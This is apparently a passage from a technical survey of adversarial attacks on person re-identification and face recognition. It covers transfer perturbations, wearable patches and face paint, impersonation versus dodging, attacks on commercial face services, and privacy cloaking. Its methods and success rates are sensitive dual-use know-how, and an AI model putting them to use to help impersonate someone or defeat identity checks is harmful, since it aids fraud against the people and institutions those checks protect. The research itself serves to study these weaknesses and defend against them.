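Some surveillance systems have to match colour pictures taken by day with infrared pictures taken at night. A perturbation that depends on colour has little effect on infrared pictures, so the attacker needs one that works on both. *Cross-Modality Perturbation Synergy Attack for Person Re-identification* (Gong, Zhong et al., 2024) computes a universal perturbation with gradients from both types of picture. *Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks and Ranking Disruption for Visible-Infrared Person Re-Identification* (Yang et al., 2024) uses a loss that widens the difference between the visible and infrared embeddings. *Modality Unified Attack for Omni-Modality Person Re-Identification* (Bian, Liu et al., 2025) trains a separate generator for each type of picture and reports transfer to a new model and dataset with a budget of 8. The attack lowered mAP by 24%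 for visible-light queries (from 60.1% to 45.5%) and by 49% for infrared queries (from 56.1% to 28.8%). Both reductions are smaller than the 72% that AP-Attack achieved at the same budget on colour pictures alone, although the tests used different victims. Infrared queries may be easier to attack because they contain no colour for the network to use.

### Printed clothing patterns and patches

All the attacks so far alter a digital picture after the camera has taken it. A pedestrian who can't alter the picture can instead wear a printed pattern, which has no limit on pixel changes but has to work from several angles. *advPattern* (2019) designs such patterns by pulling together the embeddings of the wearer's pictures from the same camera and pushing apart those from different cameras. In physical tests, rank-1 accuracy for the wearer fell from 87.9% to 27.1%. When the wearer tried to impersonate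 a specific person, the search ranked that person first 47.1% of the time, with an mAP of 67.9%. The attacker had full access to the model, so these figures do not measure transfer.

Claudel, Guo and Xing (2026), in *AI Evasion and Impersonation Attacks on Facial Re-Identification with Activation Map Explanations*, tested whether patches transfer from an OSNet to a ResNet-50. They made the patches with a generator and pasted them into the images digitally. The patches cut the ResNet-50's mAP from 72% to 0.4%, the same level as in the white-box test, while a random patch left it at 68%. The drop therefore came from the pattern, not just from covering part of the person. However, both networks were trained on Market-1501 with the same losses, so only the architecture differed.

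The texture of these patches could attract attention, so Claudel and colleagues also used a diffusion model to make natural-looking ones. These reduced mAP to 5% on the OSNet but only to 43% on the ResNet-50, where the first result was still correct for 87% of queries. Making a patch three times smaller could also raise the mAP from 0.3% to 60%. An inconspicuous patch therefore loses most of its effect on an unknown system.

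Patches can also target systems that combine visible and infrared cameras. *Generative Adversarial Patches for Physical Attacks on Cross-Modal Pedestrian Re-Identification* (2024) uses a generator to make them from reversed edge features, without feedback from the victim model. Edges suit this attack because they appear in both visible and infrared images, whereas colour does not.

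## Dodging and impersonation are different goals in face matching

An attack on pedestrian search succeeds once the true match drops far enough down the list of results. A face matcher gives a yes-or-no answer for each pair of photographs, and an attacker may want to turn a yes into a no (dodging) or a no into a yes (impersonation). *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (Nazari, Branco and Jourdan, 2023) mentions a company that allegedly used face recognition to keep a lawyer out of its venues because the lawyer's firm represented clients in litigation against it. The lawyer, or someone who wants to keep their online photographs out of face searches, would only need to dodge. A thief with a stolen phone only needs to impersonate its owner. A wanted criminal who applies for a licence in another person's name needs to do both with the same photograph.

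An attacker who impersonates someone to a classifier also dodges recognition, because the classifier gives each image only one label. A face matcher makes a separate decision for each pair of images, so it can accept the same photograph as both the attacker and the person being impersonated.

### Two threshold conditions

Let a be the embedding of a stored photograph of the attacker, b the embedding of the target image (a photograph of the person to impersonate), and u the embedding of the perturbed photograph, all scaled to length 1. The matcher accepts a pair if its similarity is at least t.

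| Goal | Condition on the victim model | Loss to minimize on the surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Dodging | cos(u, a) < t | −‖u − a‖² = 2 cos(u, a) − 2 |
| Impersonation | cos(u, b) ≥ t | ‖u − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, b) |

Each condition involves only one of the two people, so a perturbation can meet either condition, both or neither. The losses do not contain the threshold, so PGD keeps moving the embedding after it has crossed the threshold on the surrogate. This leaves some margin for other networks.

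Suppose that the threshold is 0.3, which corresponds to an angle of about 72.5 degrees, and that a and b are at right angles. The attacker's photograph starts at a, and the perturbation turns its embedding directly towards b:

| Turn towards b | Similarity to attacker | Similarity to target | The matcher accepts it as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.174 | The attacker |
| 45° | 0.707 | 0.707 | Both people |
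| 70° | 0.342 | 0.940 | Both people |
| 80° | 0.174 | 0.985 | The target |

Impersonation begins at 17.5 degrees, but dodging begins only after 72.5 degrees. Everywhere in between, the photograph matches both people.

This gap becomes a problem when the perturbation has to transfer. If the attacker uses only the impersonation loss, the embedding turns by at most 90 degrees on the surrogate, because the loss is zero once u equals b. An unseen network usually responds less strongly. If it turns the embedding half as far, to 45 degrees, impersonation still succeeds but the attacker remains recognizable. In this example, impersonation succeeds if the unseen network turns the embedding at least 19% as far as the surrogate did, while dodging requires more than 81%.

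### Photographs that match several people

Some photographs match two people without any attack. Zhou and Ling (2024), in *PPR*, found such cases in the LFW dataset, mostly involving people who look alike.

An attacker can make one photograph match far more than two people. Nazari and colleagues attacked a FaceNet model at a false accept rate of 0.1%, which corresponds to a threshold angle of about 64 degrees. They divided the embeddings of the 5,749 people in LFW into nine groups and searched for a point close to as many members of each group as possible. They then perturbed one photograph of Albert Einstein towards each point. The nine versions look alike to a casual observer, but together they matched 58.5% of the people, an average of at least 370 for each version.

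The method also worked on people the attacker had not used. Ten versions computed for 2,500 people matched 60.2% of those people and 56.9% of another 2,500. Nazari and colleagues had full access to the network throughout, so they tested transfer to new identities but not to new models.

### How often a transferred impersonation also dodges

Zhou and Ling measured how often impersonation also hides the attacker. They computed impersonation perturbations on MobileFace, a small face network, using the DI attack, which randomly resizes and pads the image in each round. The attack ran for 200 rounds with a budget of 10. They then tested the perturbed photographs on FaceNet and on IR152, a much deeper network, setting every threshold at a false accept rate of 0.1% on LFW.

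On MobileFace itself, 99.2% of the photographs also dodged. On FaceNet only 18.2% did, and on IR152 only 2.2%. Their published rates also make it possible to work out how the photographs divide between the four possible outcomes:

| The matcher accepts the photograph as | MobileFace (white-box) | FaceNet | IR152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker only | 0.0% | 56.9% | 80.2% |
| Both people | 0.8% | 24.9% | 17.6% |
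| The target only | 99.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Neither | 0.0% | 10.2% | 1.4% |

The criminal in the licence example needs the third outcome. It almost always occurs on the attacker's own network, but in fewer than one in ten cases on FaceNet and one in a hundred on IR152. The usual impersonation rate adds up the second and third rows, giving 32.9% on FaceNet and 18.4% on IR152, so it greatly overstates how often this attacker would succeed. Zhou and Ling repeated the test with six other attacks designed to transfer better. Between 76 and 99% of the successful transferred impersonations still matched the attacker, depending on the attack and the victim model.

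The dodging rates are somewhat pessimistic because Zhou and Ling compare each perturbed photograph with its unperturbed original rather than with another picture of the attacker. The embedding therefore has to move 72.5 degrees from that of the original for the similarity to fall below a threshold of 0.3. If the stored picture were a different one, with a similarity of 0.6 before the attack, the embedding would have to move only about 19 degrees farther from it.

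### Fitting both goals into one perturbation

An attacker who wants both outcomes can minimize a weighted sum of the two losses:

L = λ · ‖u − b‖² − ‖u − a‖²

The two goals are compatible in embedding space. If the two people are at right angles, turning the embedding from the attacker a towards the target b serves both goals up to 90 degrees, and the dodging loss then pushes it farther. With λ = 1, the summed loss is lowest at 135 degrees from the attacker, where the similarity is −0.707 to the attacker and 0.707 to the target. For dodging to succeed on an unseen network, that network would then only have to turn the embedding 54% as far as the surrogate did, instead of 81% if the surrogate had stopped at 90 degrees.

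The goals conflict because each pixel value can only go up or down, within the budget. If raising a value brings the embedding closer to both people, the change helps impersonation but harms dodging, and λ determines which goal takes priority. Zhou and Ling found that running the attack longer with more weight on dodging does not solve this. They argue that the new changes disrupt the pattern that the impersonation depends on.

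Their method, called PPR, borrows the idea of pruning, in which developers delete the least important weights of a network to make it smaller. PPR prunes the perturbation instead:

1. Run the attack on the surrogate with the weighted sum of both losses.
2. Sort all the pixel values by how much the attack has changed them, and restore the original value wherever the change is smallest. In the main ablation test, this frees 20% of the values.
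3. Run the attack again with a lower λ, which favours dodging, but change only the freed values.
4. Keep every change within the original budget, and stop after the planned number of rounds.

The next table shows what each step contributes when the attacker uses MobileFace and the DI attack. The last column averages the impersonation rates on FaceNet and IR152.

| Version of the attack | Dodging, FaceNet | Dodging, IR152 | Impersonation, average |
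|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation loss only | 18.2% | 2.2% | 25.6% |
| Weighted sum | 26.5% | 3.9% | 26.0% |
| Weighted sum, then further optimization without pruning | 23.2% | 3.4% | 25.8% |
| Weighted sum, random 20% of changes removed | 4.4% | 0.6% | 15.1% |
| Weighted sum, smallest 20% of changes removed | 24.8% | 3.4% | 25.4% |
| Smallest 20% removed and refilled (PPR) | 35.5% | 6.8% | 25.9% |

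Removing the smallest changes barely weakens the attack, whereas removing the same number at random eliminates most of the dodging and much of the impersonation. Replacing the smallest changes with new ones roughly doubles the dodging rate compared with using the impersonation loss alone. Replacing too many weakens the attack, because some of the changes removed are ones that matter.

Pruning eases the conflict, but FaceNet still recognizes the attacker in almost two-thirds of the photographs, and IR152 does in 93%. Zhou and Ling report success rates for dodging and impersonation separately, so it is unclear how many of the pruned photographs achieve both goals.

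A better attack can matter as much as pruning. Before pruning, DA, another method of optimizing both goals, achieved dodging for 35.6% of the photographs on FaceNet and 11.0% on IR152, with an average impersonation rate of 37.4%. PPR raised the dodging rates to 44.9% and 17.5% and left the impersonation rate almost unchanged at 37.8%.

### Which goal transfers better when the attacker pursues only one

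The low dodging rates above come from attacks that mainly aim at impersonation, so they do not show that dodging itself transfers badly. A fair comparison optimizes each goal separately, with the same surrogate and budget.

Khedr, Xiong and He (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, report results for both dodging and impersonation on nine unseen networks. Their own attack identifies the visible attributes of a face, such as hair colour or glasses, that most affect the embedding, and edits them with an image generator. This attack does not limit how much each pixel can change, but they also tested PGD and the momentum attack for both goals with a per-pixel budget of 8.

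Byun, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples through Object-Based Diverse Input*, draw the perturbed photograph on a three-dimensional object, such as a pillow, and compute gradients from pictures of it at random angles and in random light. They tested 500 pairs of LFW photographs on three unseen networks, with a budget of 8 for dodging but 16 for impersonation. The table averages each study's results over its unseen networks:

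| Study and surrogate | Attack | Budget, dodging / impersonation | Dodging | Impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khedr and colleagues, FaceNet | Momentum | 8 / 8 | 49.7% | 25.2% |
| Khedr and colleagues, ArcFace | Momentum | 8 / 8 | 63.1% | 50.8% |
| Khedr and colleagues, FaceNet | Attribute editing | No pixel limit | 60.1% | 42.6% |
| Khedr and colleagues, ArcFace | Attribute editing | No pixel limit | 75.9% | 58.4% |
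| Byun and colleagues, ArcFace | Random resizing with momentum | 8 / 16 | 83.5% | 56.5% |
| Byun and colleagues, ArcFace | Object-based, strongest version | 8 / 16 | 93.9% | 73.4% |

Dodging transfers better than impersonation in every row. Byun and colleagues gave dodging half the budget and it still transferred better, so its lead would presumably be larger with equal budgets. The momentum results from Khedr and colleagues are the cleanest evidence, because they used the same budget for both goals and set all thresholds at a false accept rate of 0.1%.

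Measuring the matcher's errors without an attack would make the comparison firmer, because those errors would count as successful attacks. Impersonation at that threshold succeeds about 0.1% of the time without an attack, but dodging succeeds whenever the matcher wrongly rejects two ordinary photographs of the same person, which happens more often with a weak network or difficult photographs.

Dodging leads even though the embedding in the earlier example had to turn by 72.5 degrees to dodge and only 17.5 degrees to impersonate. That example assumed that the embedding moves straight towards the target, but on an unseen network, much of the movement goes in other directions. Suppose that a perturbation turns the embedding 75 degrees away from the attacker, along a path 75 degrees off the direct path to the target. The similarity is then 0.26 to the attacker and 0.25 to the target, so with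 a threshold of 0.3, dodging succeeds and impersonation fails. Dodging can use any direction away from the attacker's stored photograph, whereas impersonation needs a particular direction that differs between networks.

If this explanation is right, dodging's lead over impersonation should shrink when the surrogate and the victim have learned similar embeddings. The results from Khedr and colleagues fit this prediction. With FaceNet, a poor surrogate for the other networks, the momentum attack succeeded at dodging about twice as often as at impersonation. With ArcFace as the surrogate and a CosFace model as the victim, which share a type of architecture and a similar training loss, the two rates were 69.8% and 69.7%.

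Impersonation is usually the easier goal on the attacker's own network, where the direction to the target is known exactly. *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) searched for the smallest perturbation that achieves each goal on 15 face networks. With an iterative attack much like PGD, the median perturbation was smaller for impersonation on 14 of them. Both goals needed perturbations of only 0.8 to 1.8 on the 0 to 255 scale. Yang and colleagues still conclude that impersonation is harder overall, presumably because of their transfer tests. An attacker who compares the two goals on the surrogate could therefore easily pick the one that transfers worse.

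### The effect of the threshold

A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder and dodging easier. For two people at right angles, the turns needed are:

| Similarity threshold | Turn needed to impersonate | Turn needed to dodge | Between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11.5° | 78.5° | Matches both people |
| 0.3 | 17.5° | 72.5° | Matches both people |
| 0.5 | 30° | 60° | Matches both people |
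| 0.8 | 53° | 37° | Matches neither |

The two angles are equal at a threshold of 0.707. The networks that Yang and colleagues tested have much lower thresholds, equivalent to similarities between 0.16 and 0.46, so photographs that match both people are a realistic problem for attackers.

In Yang and colleagues' white-box results, impersonation mostly needed a larger perturbation relative to dodging on networks with higher thresholds. On the eight networks with thresholds below 0.25, impersonation needed 60 to 78% of the perturbation that dodging needed. On three networks with thresholds near 0.35, it needed 83 to 87%. FaceNet, with a threshold of 0.42, was the only network on which impersonation needed the larger perturbation. The network with the strictest threshold was an exception, with impersonation needing only 65% of the perturbation for dodging. The networks also differ in architecture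 and training, so the threshold is probably only part of the cause.

An incorrect threshold, like those that Parlayıcı and colleagues found in published evaluations, can therefore produce a false ranking of the two goals.

### Searches of a whole gallery

In one-to-many identification, whether the two goals are linked depends on how the system uses its scores. If it reports only the top-ranked person, they are linked, much as in a classifier, because only one person can be first. In the example, the target's score passes the attacker's at a turn of 45 degrees, whatever the threshold. If the system reports everyone above a threshold of 0.3, it returns both names for any turn between 17.5 and 72.5 degrees. A person reviewing a list of candidates would also see the attacker's photograph in second place.

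An attacker who isn't in the gallery has nothing to dodge and only needs to impersonate. An attacker who has several photographs in the gallery must fall below the threshold for every one of them to dodge, whereas an impersonator only needs to match one photograph of the target. Operators can offset this difference by raising the threshold for people with several stored photographs.

*Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* found that dodging was the hardest goal in its identification tests. The attackers' own faces were in the gallery, so the systems still identified them correctly. Impersonation sometimes succeeded, but only when the attacker resembled the target, and it failed across genders and races. These attacks used face synthesis instead of pixel noise, so they do not contradict the transfer results of Khedr and Byun and their colleagues. But they show that dodging, which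 is easier than impersonation in one-to-one tests, is not always easier in a search.

Someone who dodges successfully faces another risk in a large gallery, because their altered face may match strangers in it. Nazari and colleagues therefore let the attacker list several people to match and several to avoid. The lawyer, for instance, could also avoid resembling colleagues whom the company might have banned.

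In one test, they tried to match 1,000 people and avoid 500 others on FaceNet. The points they found in the embedding space matched only 7.7% of the people to avoid, but the finished photographs matched 30.2%, because the perturbations did not quite reach those points. Nazari and colleagues then made the search keep a greater distance from the people to avoid:

| Extra distance from the people to avoid | People to match who matched | People to avoid who matched |
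|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.2% |
| 3% | 42.3% | 3.0% |
| 6% | 33.7% | 0.4% |

A small safety margin thus removed most of the unwanted matches, but also some of the wanted ones. A similar margin might help a perturbation dodge on an unseen network, where the embedding usually falls much farther short. But Nazari and colleagues tested the margin only on the network they had used to compute the photographs.

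## Transfer rates between face recognition models

A perturbation almost always works on the face network used to compute it, but its success on other networks varies widely. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Beneficial Perturbation*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2022) computed impersonation perturbations on MobileFace with a budget of 10 and set the match thresholds at a false accept rate of 0.1%. The plain attack succeeded on every photograph against MobileFace, 65.4% against IRSE50, 6.7% against FaceNet and 4.4% against IR152.

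### Why a perturbation fits one network too closely

PGD follows the gradient of the surrogate, so it exploits that network's peculiarities as readily as weaknesses that all face networks share. Zhong and Deng showed this in *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attack against Deep Face Recognition* (2020) by running a plain feature attack for up to 1,500 rounds. The perturbed face kept moving closer to the target image on the surrogate, but the success rate on other networks hardly changed after the first 13 rounds, so the later rounds mostly improved the fit to the surrogate.

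Zhong and Deng also compared class-score and feature attacks between separately trained networks, a comparison that is largely missing for image search. They trained four ResNet-50 networks, each on a different collection of faces. The class-score attack aimed at the training identity that the surrogate predicted for the target image. The feature attack succeeded at least about twice as often in all twelve pairings. For example, when transferred from a network trained on VGGFace2 to one trained on MS-Celeb-1M, the class-score attack succeeded 16.0% of the time and the feature attack 32.2%. The collections may share some celebrities, but this is still good evidence that feature attacks transfer better when the surrogate has no correct label for the people in the test.

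Transfer success also depends on how the surrogate was trained. Zhong and Deng's plain feature attack succeeded on 32 to 66% of photographs when computed on a network trained on VGGFace2, but on only 5 to 11% with one trained on CASIA-WebFace, a smaller dataset. Dataset size does not fully explain the difference, because the network trained on the very large MS-Celeb-1M reached only 25 to 38%. VGGFace2's wide variation in pose, age and lighting may help. Among four networks trained on the same CASIA-WebFace images, the one trained with triplet loss was the best surrogate (27 to 61%) and the one trained with ArcFace loss was the worst (6 to 17%).

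### Varying the surrogate during the attack

An attacker can reduce overfitting to the surrogate by changing it slightly in every round, so that no single version shapes the whole perturbation. Zhong and Deng's DFANet does this with dropout. In each round, the attacker sets randomly chosen values in the output of every convolutional layer to zero, then computes the gradient. Zeroing about 10% of the values works best for a ResNet-50. Zeroing too few leaves the versions nearly identical, while zeroing too many stops the network from recognizing faces and makes its gradient useless.

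Zhou and Ling's group replaced random changes with changes that make the attacker's task harder. Their method, BPFA, perturbs the surrogate's feature maps, the grids of values that its layers produce. If ω is a feature map and L is the attacker's loss, such as the distance to the target's embedding, BPFA replaces ω with

ω + η · sign(∇L(ω))

where η is a small step size. This raises the loss, while the change to the pixels lowers it. The perturbation therefore has to work on a surrogate that keeps shifting against it. Computing the change to the feature maps would normally require a second gradient calculation, so BPFA reuses the gradients from the previous round.

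The table shows what each method adds to a plain feature attack and to a stronger one that already uses momentum and random changes to the picture. In the BPFA row, the stronger attack also includes dropout.

| Method | Surrogate and victim | Plain attack | With the method | Stronger attack | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFANet | ResNet-50 on VGGFace2 to ResNet-50 on MS-Celeb-1M | 32.2% | 75.9% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
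| BPFA | IRSE50 to IR152 | 27.3% | 50.3% | 68.2% | 71.5% |

Both gains shrink when the attacker already uses other methods, presumably because all these methods reduce the same overfitting. DFANet's gain also depends on which networks are used. When Zhou and colleagues tested it between IRSE50 and IR152, it raised the plain attack's success rate only from 27.3% to 37.5%.

Dropout and BPFA both start from a trained network. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition with Diverse Parameters* (2024), presented at CVPR in 2025, also varies the weights. It trains surrogates both from random starting weights and from those of an existing network, then attacks them together in a step called hard model aggregation. Earlier methods of this type started only from existing weights. Random starts could plausibly help, since the experiments on digit ranking showed that networks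 that differ only in their starting weights can respond quite differently to the same perturbation.

*Sibling-Attack* (2023) adds variety through a second task, computing gradients from both a face recognition network and a network that recognizes facial attributes. The two tasks use related but different image information, so a perturbation that works on both is less likely to rely on features specific to one network. On publicly available face networks, this raised the success rate by an average of 12.61% over earlier attacks.

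### Editing attributes, and the importance of the victim

An attacker can use an image generator to change visible features that many networks respond to, instead of adding faint noise. In *Boosting Transferability of Targeted Adversarial Examples via Hierarchical Generative Networks*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2021) offer some evidence for this approach from ImageNet classifiers. When they amplified the patterns made by their trained generator, other networks classified the patterns themselves as the target class, while patterns from a momentum attack behaved like noise.

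The attribute attack by Khedr and colleagues changes one attribute at a time and picks the change that most reduces similarity to the original on the surrogate model. It then adjusts that edit until the embedding is close enough to the target's. With ArcFace as the surrogate, the attack impersonated the target in 80.5% of attempts against one victim model, an IR50 network trained with the CosFace loss. Editing the two most important attributes instead of one lowered the rate to 73.0%. A simpler version that edited randomly chosen attributes succeeded in 49.5% of attempts.

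The next table compares the attribute attack with a momentum attack that had a budget of 8. All values are impersonation rates for images computed on ArcFace.

| Victim model | Momentum attack | Attribute editing |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 25.8% | 27.6% |
| FaceNet | 29.3% | 37.2% |
| CosFace | 48.9% | 54.2% |
| IR50, softmax loss | 51.9% | 65.9% |
| IR50, SphereFace loss | 52.7% | 58.5% |
| SphereFace | 56.3% | 62.1% |
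| ShuffleNet V2 | 56.7% | 65.6% |
| MobileFace | 65.8% | 74.3% |
| IR50, CosFace loss | 69.7% | 80.5% |

The momentum attack's success rate varies by as much as 44 percentage points between victim models, whereas different attacks on the same victim differ by 2 to 14 points. An average over several victims therefore reflects the choice of victims as much as the attack.

Khedr and colleagues suggest that perturbations transfer well between networks with the same type of architecture, which would explain the high success rate on the IR50 network trained with the CosFace loss. But the rate was about 17 points lower on the other two IR50 networks, so the training loss also matters. MobileFace and ShuffleNet, two small networks designed for phones, were among the easiest to attack. Transfer also depends on direction. The momentum attack succeeded on 29.3% of tries from ArcFace to FaceNet, but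 on only 13.4% from FaceNet to ArcFace.

### Cropping and resizing

Before a face network receives a photograph, other software detects, crops and resizes the face. To isolate the effect of these steps, Croft and colleagues gave the attacker the victim's ArcFace network and varied only the preprocessing. They ran three dodging attacks on 3,000 photographs of 300 people, using seven face detectors and four resizing methods.

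When the attacker and the system used the same detector, at least 99% of the photographs evaded a match. With different detectors, the rate fell as low as 22%, for LowKey perturbations computed with MediaPipe or Centerface and tested with OpenCV. Each detector cuts out a slightly different area, which shifts and rescales the perturbation before it reaches the network. Among three detectors that crop faces similarly (MTCNN, YOLO and RetinaFace), success rates stayed at or above 98%. But in a test of perturbations made with Centerface, the overlap between crops explained only about 15% of the variation in how much the attack weakened.

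The resizing method made little difference. LowKey photographs had an average similarity of −0.45 to −0.59 to their originals, whichever resizing methods the attacker and the system used. The exception was a momentum attack computed with nearest-neighbour resizing, which keeps some pixels and discards the rest. This attack failed even when it did not have to transfer to a different resizing method, leaving the similarity at 0.87 when the system also used nearest-neighbour resizing.

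The perturbation can also change how the detector crops the face. In these tests, Croft and colleagues normally reused the crop from the unperturbed photograph. When they ran MTCNN again on the LowKey photographs, the crop shifted slightly and the average similarity rose from −0.58 to −0.30. The success rates above are therefore somewhat too favourable to the attacker.

To recover the lost success, Croft and colleagues averaged the loss in every round over nine versions of the picture: five crops from randomly chosen detectors and four random resizings. The table shows dodging rates for perturbations based on MTCNN.

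| Attack | System uses MTCNN | System uses OpenCV | System uses OpenCV, attack uses varied crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| LowKey | 100% | 66% | 90% |
| Momentum | 100% | 69% | 89% |
| TIP-IM | 99% | 84% | 90% |

Varying the crops recovered about 70% of the loss for LowKey, 65% for the momentum attack and 40% for TIP-IM, which already used random rotations and shifts. The test shows that an attacker can cope with not knowing which common detector a system uses, but the attacker's crops came from the same software library as the systems under attack, so a detector outside that library might cause a larger loss.

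### Synthetic faces and commercial services

Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, generate a new face instead of perturbing a photograph. The face looks unlike the target, for example because it has a different gender, but the matcher accepts it as the same person.

The method relies on a finding by Kim and colleagues that faces with a shared attribute, such as being male, largely fill a k-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional embedding space. The squared cosine between a random direction and the closest direction in that subspace is k/d on average. With k = 100 and d = 512, this gives a typical cosine similarity of √(100/512) ≈ 0.44, or an angle of about 64 degrees. Many matchers accept pairs up to about 70 degrees apart, so the subspace usually contains a male face that matches a given woman.

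Without access to the victim's network, the attacker generates 100 reference faces with the chosen attribute and asks the service to score the target's photograph against each of them. The attacker uses the 100 scores to work out how to combine the reference faces' embeddings from their own network, and another network turns the combined embedding into a picture. The attacker also needs the service's scores for all pairs of reference faces (10,000 scores, or about half that if the order of a pair doesn't matter), but only once. No comparison depends on an earlier result, so the attacker can send them all together.

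The table shows how often the generated faces matched their targets on Amazon's CompareFaces service at its default threshold. Only the first column of results measures pure transfer. FairFace is a face dataset balanced by race and gender.

| Generated faces and source of targets | No scores from the service | With 100 scores per target |
|---|---|---|
| Male faces, LFW | 48.0% | 91.5% |
| Female faces, LFW | 23.8% | 86.5% |
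| Male faces, FairFace | 0.01% | 93.9% |
| Female faces, FairFace | 0% | 91.0% |

Using the scores barely changes the attacker's effort but greatly improves the result, especially on FairFace, where transfer alone almost always failed. At the much stricter threshold of 0.99, even the attack with scores succeeded on at most 13.7% of the targets in the table. Kim and colleagues noticed that some photographs consistently fail in transfer attacks, including ordinary iterative ones.

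Ordinary perturbations can also transfer to commercial services without any trial comparisons. In 2020, Zhong and Deng computed impersonation perturbations on three networks at once, with a budget of 10, and submitted them to Face++. Depending on the networks' training data, 84 to 88% succeeded at a false accept rate of 0.1% and 57 to 74% at 0.001%. Dropout contributed only 2 to 5 points to these rates. *Sibling-Attack* reports a much larger average improvement of 55.77% over earlier attacks on Face++ and Microsoft's service. Kim and colleagues' synthetic faces, in another test on Amazon's service with celebrity photographs, succeeded on 22 to 63% of targets by transfer alone and on 92 to 99% when the attack used the service's scores. Providers can replace their networks at any time, so the older rates may not hold for current services. Usage limits also slow attacks that need many comparisons.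 Microsoft's free tier allowed 20 requests a minute in 2025, so an attack with 20,000 queries would take almost 17 hours.

### Forehead patches

An attack with about that many queries produced the forehead patch in Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*. The patch starts as a blank rectangle. In each round, the attacker tries 32 random blurred spots and keeps the one that most reduces the similarity between photographs of the same person. Kaznacheev and colleagues used only similarity scores from an ArcFace network, and needed between 10,000 and 20,000 queries. They then tested the finished patch on FaceNet and SphereFace without querying either, so those two results are pure transfer. The table gives dodging rates on LFW for patches added digitally:

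| Patch | ArcFace (queried) | FaceNet (transfer) | SphereFace (transfer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.3% | 15.9% | 29.4% |
| Another person's forehead | 5.7% | 68.2% | 58.1% |
| Optimized patch | 80.7% | 86.4% | 98.9% |

The optimized patch worked better on the two unseen networks than on the one used to design it, mainly because those networks are fragile. Pasting in someone else's forehead defeated FaceNet in 68.2% of cases, so optimization added only 18 points there, compared with 75 on ArcFace.

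Ten people then wore the printed patch in one-minute videos, indoors and outdoors. FaceNet misidentified them in 92 to 99% of frames and ArcFace in 63 to 72%. Kaznacheev and colleagues do not report how often the same people were misidentified without the patch, so it is unclear how much of FaceNet's failure was due to the patch. The patch is also easy to see. Most of its effect comes from a strip just above the eyebrows, so the wearer could trim the top without weakening it much.

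### Face paint and transformer-based networks

Many of the networks in these tests are convolutional and several years old. *Adversarial Camouflage* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) included three newer transformer-based networks in a test of face paint. The paint forms stripes or chevrons, and the same pattern is used for everyone. The researchers used gradients to find the width, angle and colours that most reduced the similarity between photographs of the same person.

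Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested the most effective patterns by using an image generator to paint them onto 92 photographs. Then 20 volunteers wore two of the patterns, and a random one for comparison. The table shows recognition accuracy for the best pattern, which they had optimized on TransFace, so the results for the other networks measure transfer.

| Network | Type | Simulated paint | Volunteers, no paint | Volunteers, random pattern | Volunteers, best pattern |
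|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFace (surrogate) | Transformer | 49.7% | 100.0% | 97.1% | 90.7% |
| SwinFace | Transformer | 48.7% | 99.7% | 98.5% | 94.1% |
| EdgeFace | Transformer | 44.2% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% |
| IResNet-100 | Convolutional | 11.7% | 100.0% | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| IResNet-50 | Convolutional | 31.0% | 99.4% | 95.7% | 80.1% |
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | Convolutional | 16.2% | 99.5% | 90.8% | 48.7% |

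In the simulation, the transformers kept far more of their accuracy than the convolutional networks, much as they do in person re-identification. On the volunteers' real faces, IResNet-100 did as well as the transformers, and so did the smaller IResNet-18, with 97.2%, so these results don't show that transformers as a group are harder to attack. They also cast doubt on using the simulation to predict which networks will resist a pattern, since IResNet-100 was one of the weakest networks in the simulation.

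Kim and colleagues' synthetic faces succeeded against another vision transformer in 58 to 100% of cases, but the researchers used scores from that network, so this is not a transfer result either.

Face paint may be more effective against stricter matchers. Several volunteers reported that they couldn't unlock their phones with Face ID while wearing a pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that phones use a high threshold because a false match would be harmful. In their own tests, the paint clearly lowered the similarity between photographs of the same person, but often left it above the threshold for a match.

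## Face cloaks and recognition models trained later

People who want to stay out of face searches can perturb their photographs before posting them, which researchers call cloaking. In technical terms, the user is the attacker, and the victim model belongs to a company or agency that collects pictures from the web. The user does not know which network the company or agency runs now or will run in five years.

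### Spoiling the gallery or the searched photograph

A cloak can work in two ways, which *DivTrackee versus DynTracker* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) calls gallery-target and query-target protection. In gallery cloaking, the company stores the perturbed photographs under the user's name and later compares them with a clean picture, for example from a street camera. In query cloaking, the company already has clean photographs of the user and tries to identify the person in a perturbed one.

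Suppose a system accepts matches with a similarity of at least 0.40, and a camera picture of the user has a similarity of 0.10 to their cloaked photographs and 0.35 to the most similar stranger. The search finds no match. If the gallery also holds one clean photograph of the user with a similarity of 0.70, the search identifies the user, no matter how many cloaked photographs the gallery holds. A gallery cloak therefore has to cover all of a person's stored photographs. A query cloak protects one picture at a time, and that picture has to meet the dodging condition for every stored photograph of the user.

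### Face-Off

*Face-Off* (Chandrasekaran, Gao and colleagues, 2020) cloaks the query to stop social media platforms from tagging people automatically. The software crops the face, shrinks it to the surrogate's input size and computes a perturbation that moves its embedding away from those of the user's other photographs or towards those of another chosen person. It then enlarges the perturbation, multiplies it by an amplification factor and adds it to the original picture. The surrogates were versions of FaceNet and of CenterNet, a network trained to keep each person's embeddings close to their average.

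In August 2018, researchers submitted pictures of Matt Damon, perturbed to resemble Leonardo DiCaprio, to the face recognition services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. When the perturbation was amplified enough, all three services stopped matching the pictures to Damon. Evading Face++ took a perturbation about twice as large as evading Microsoft's service did.

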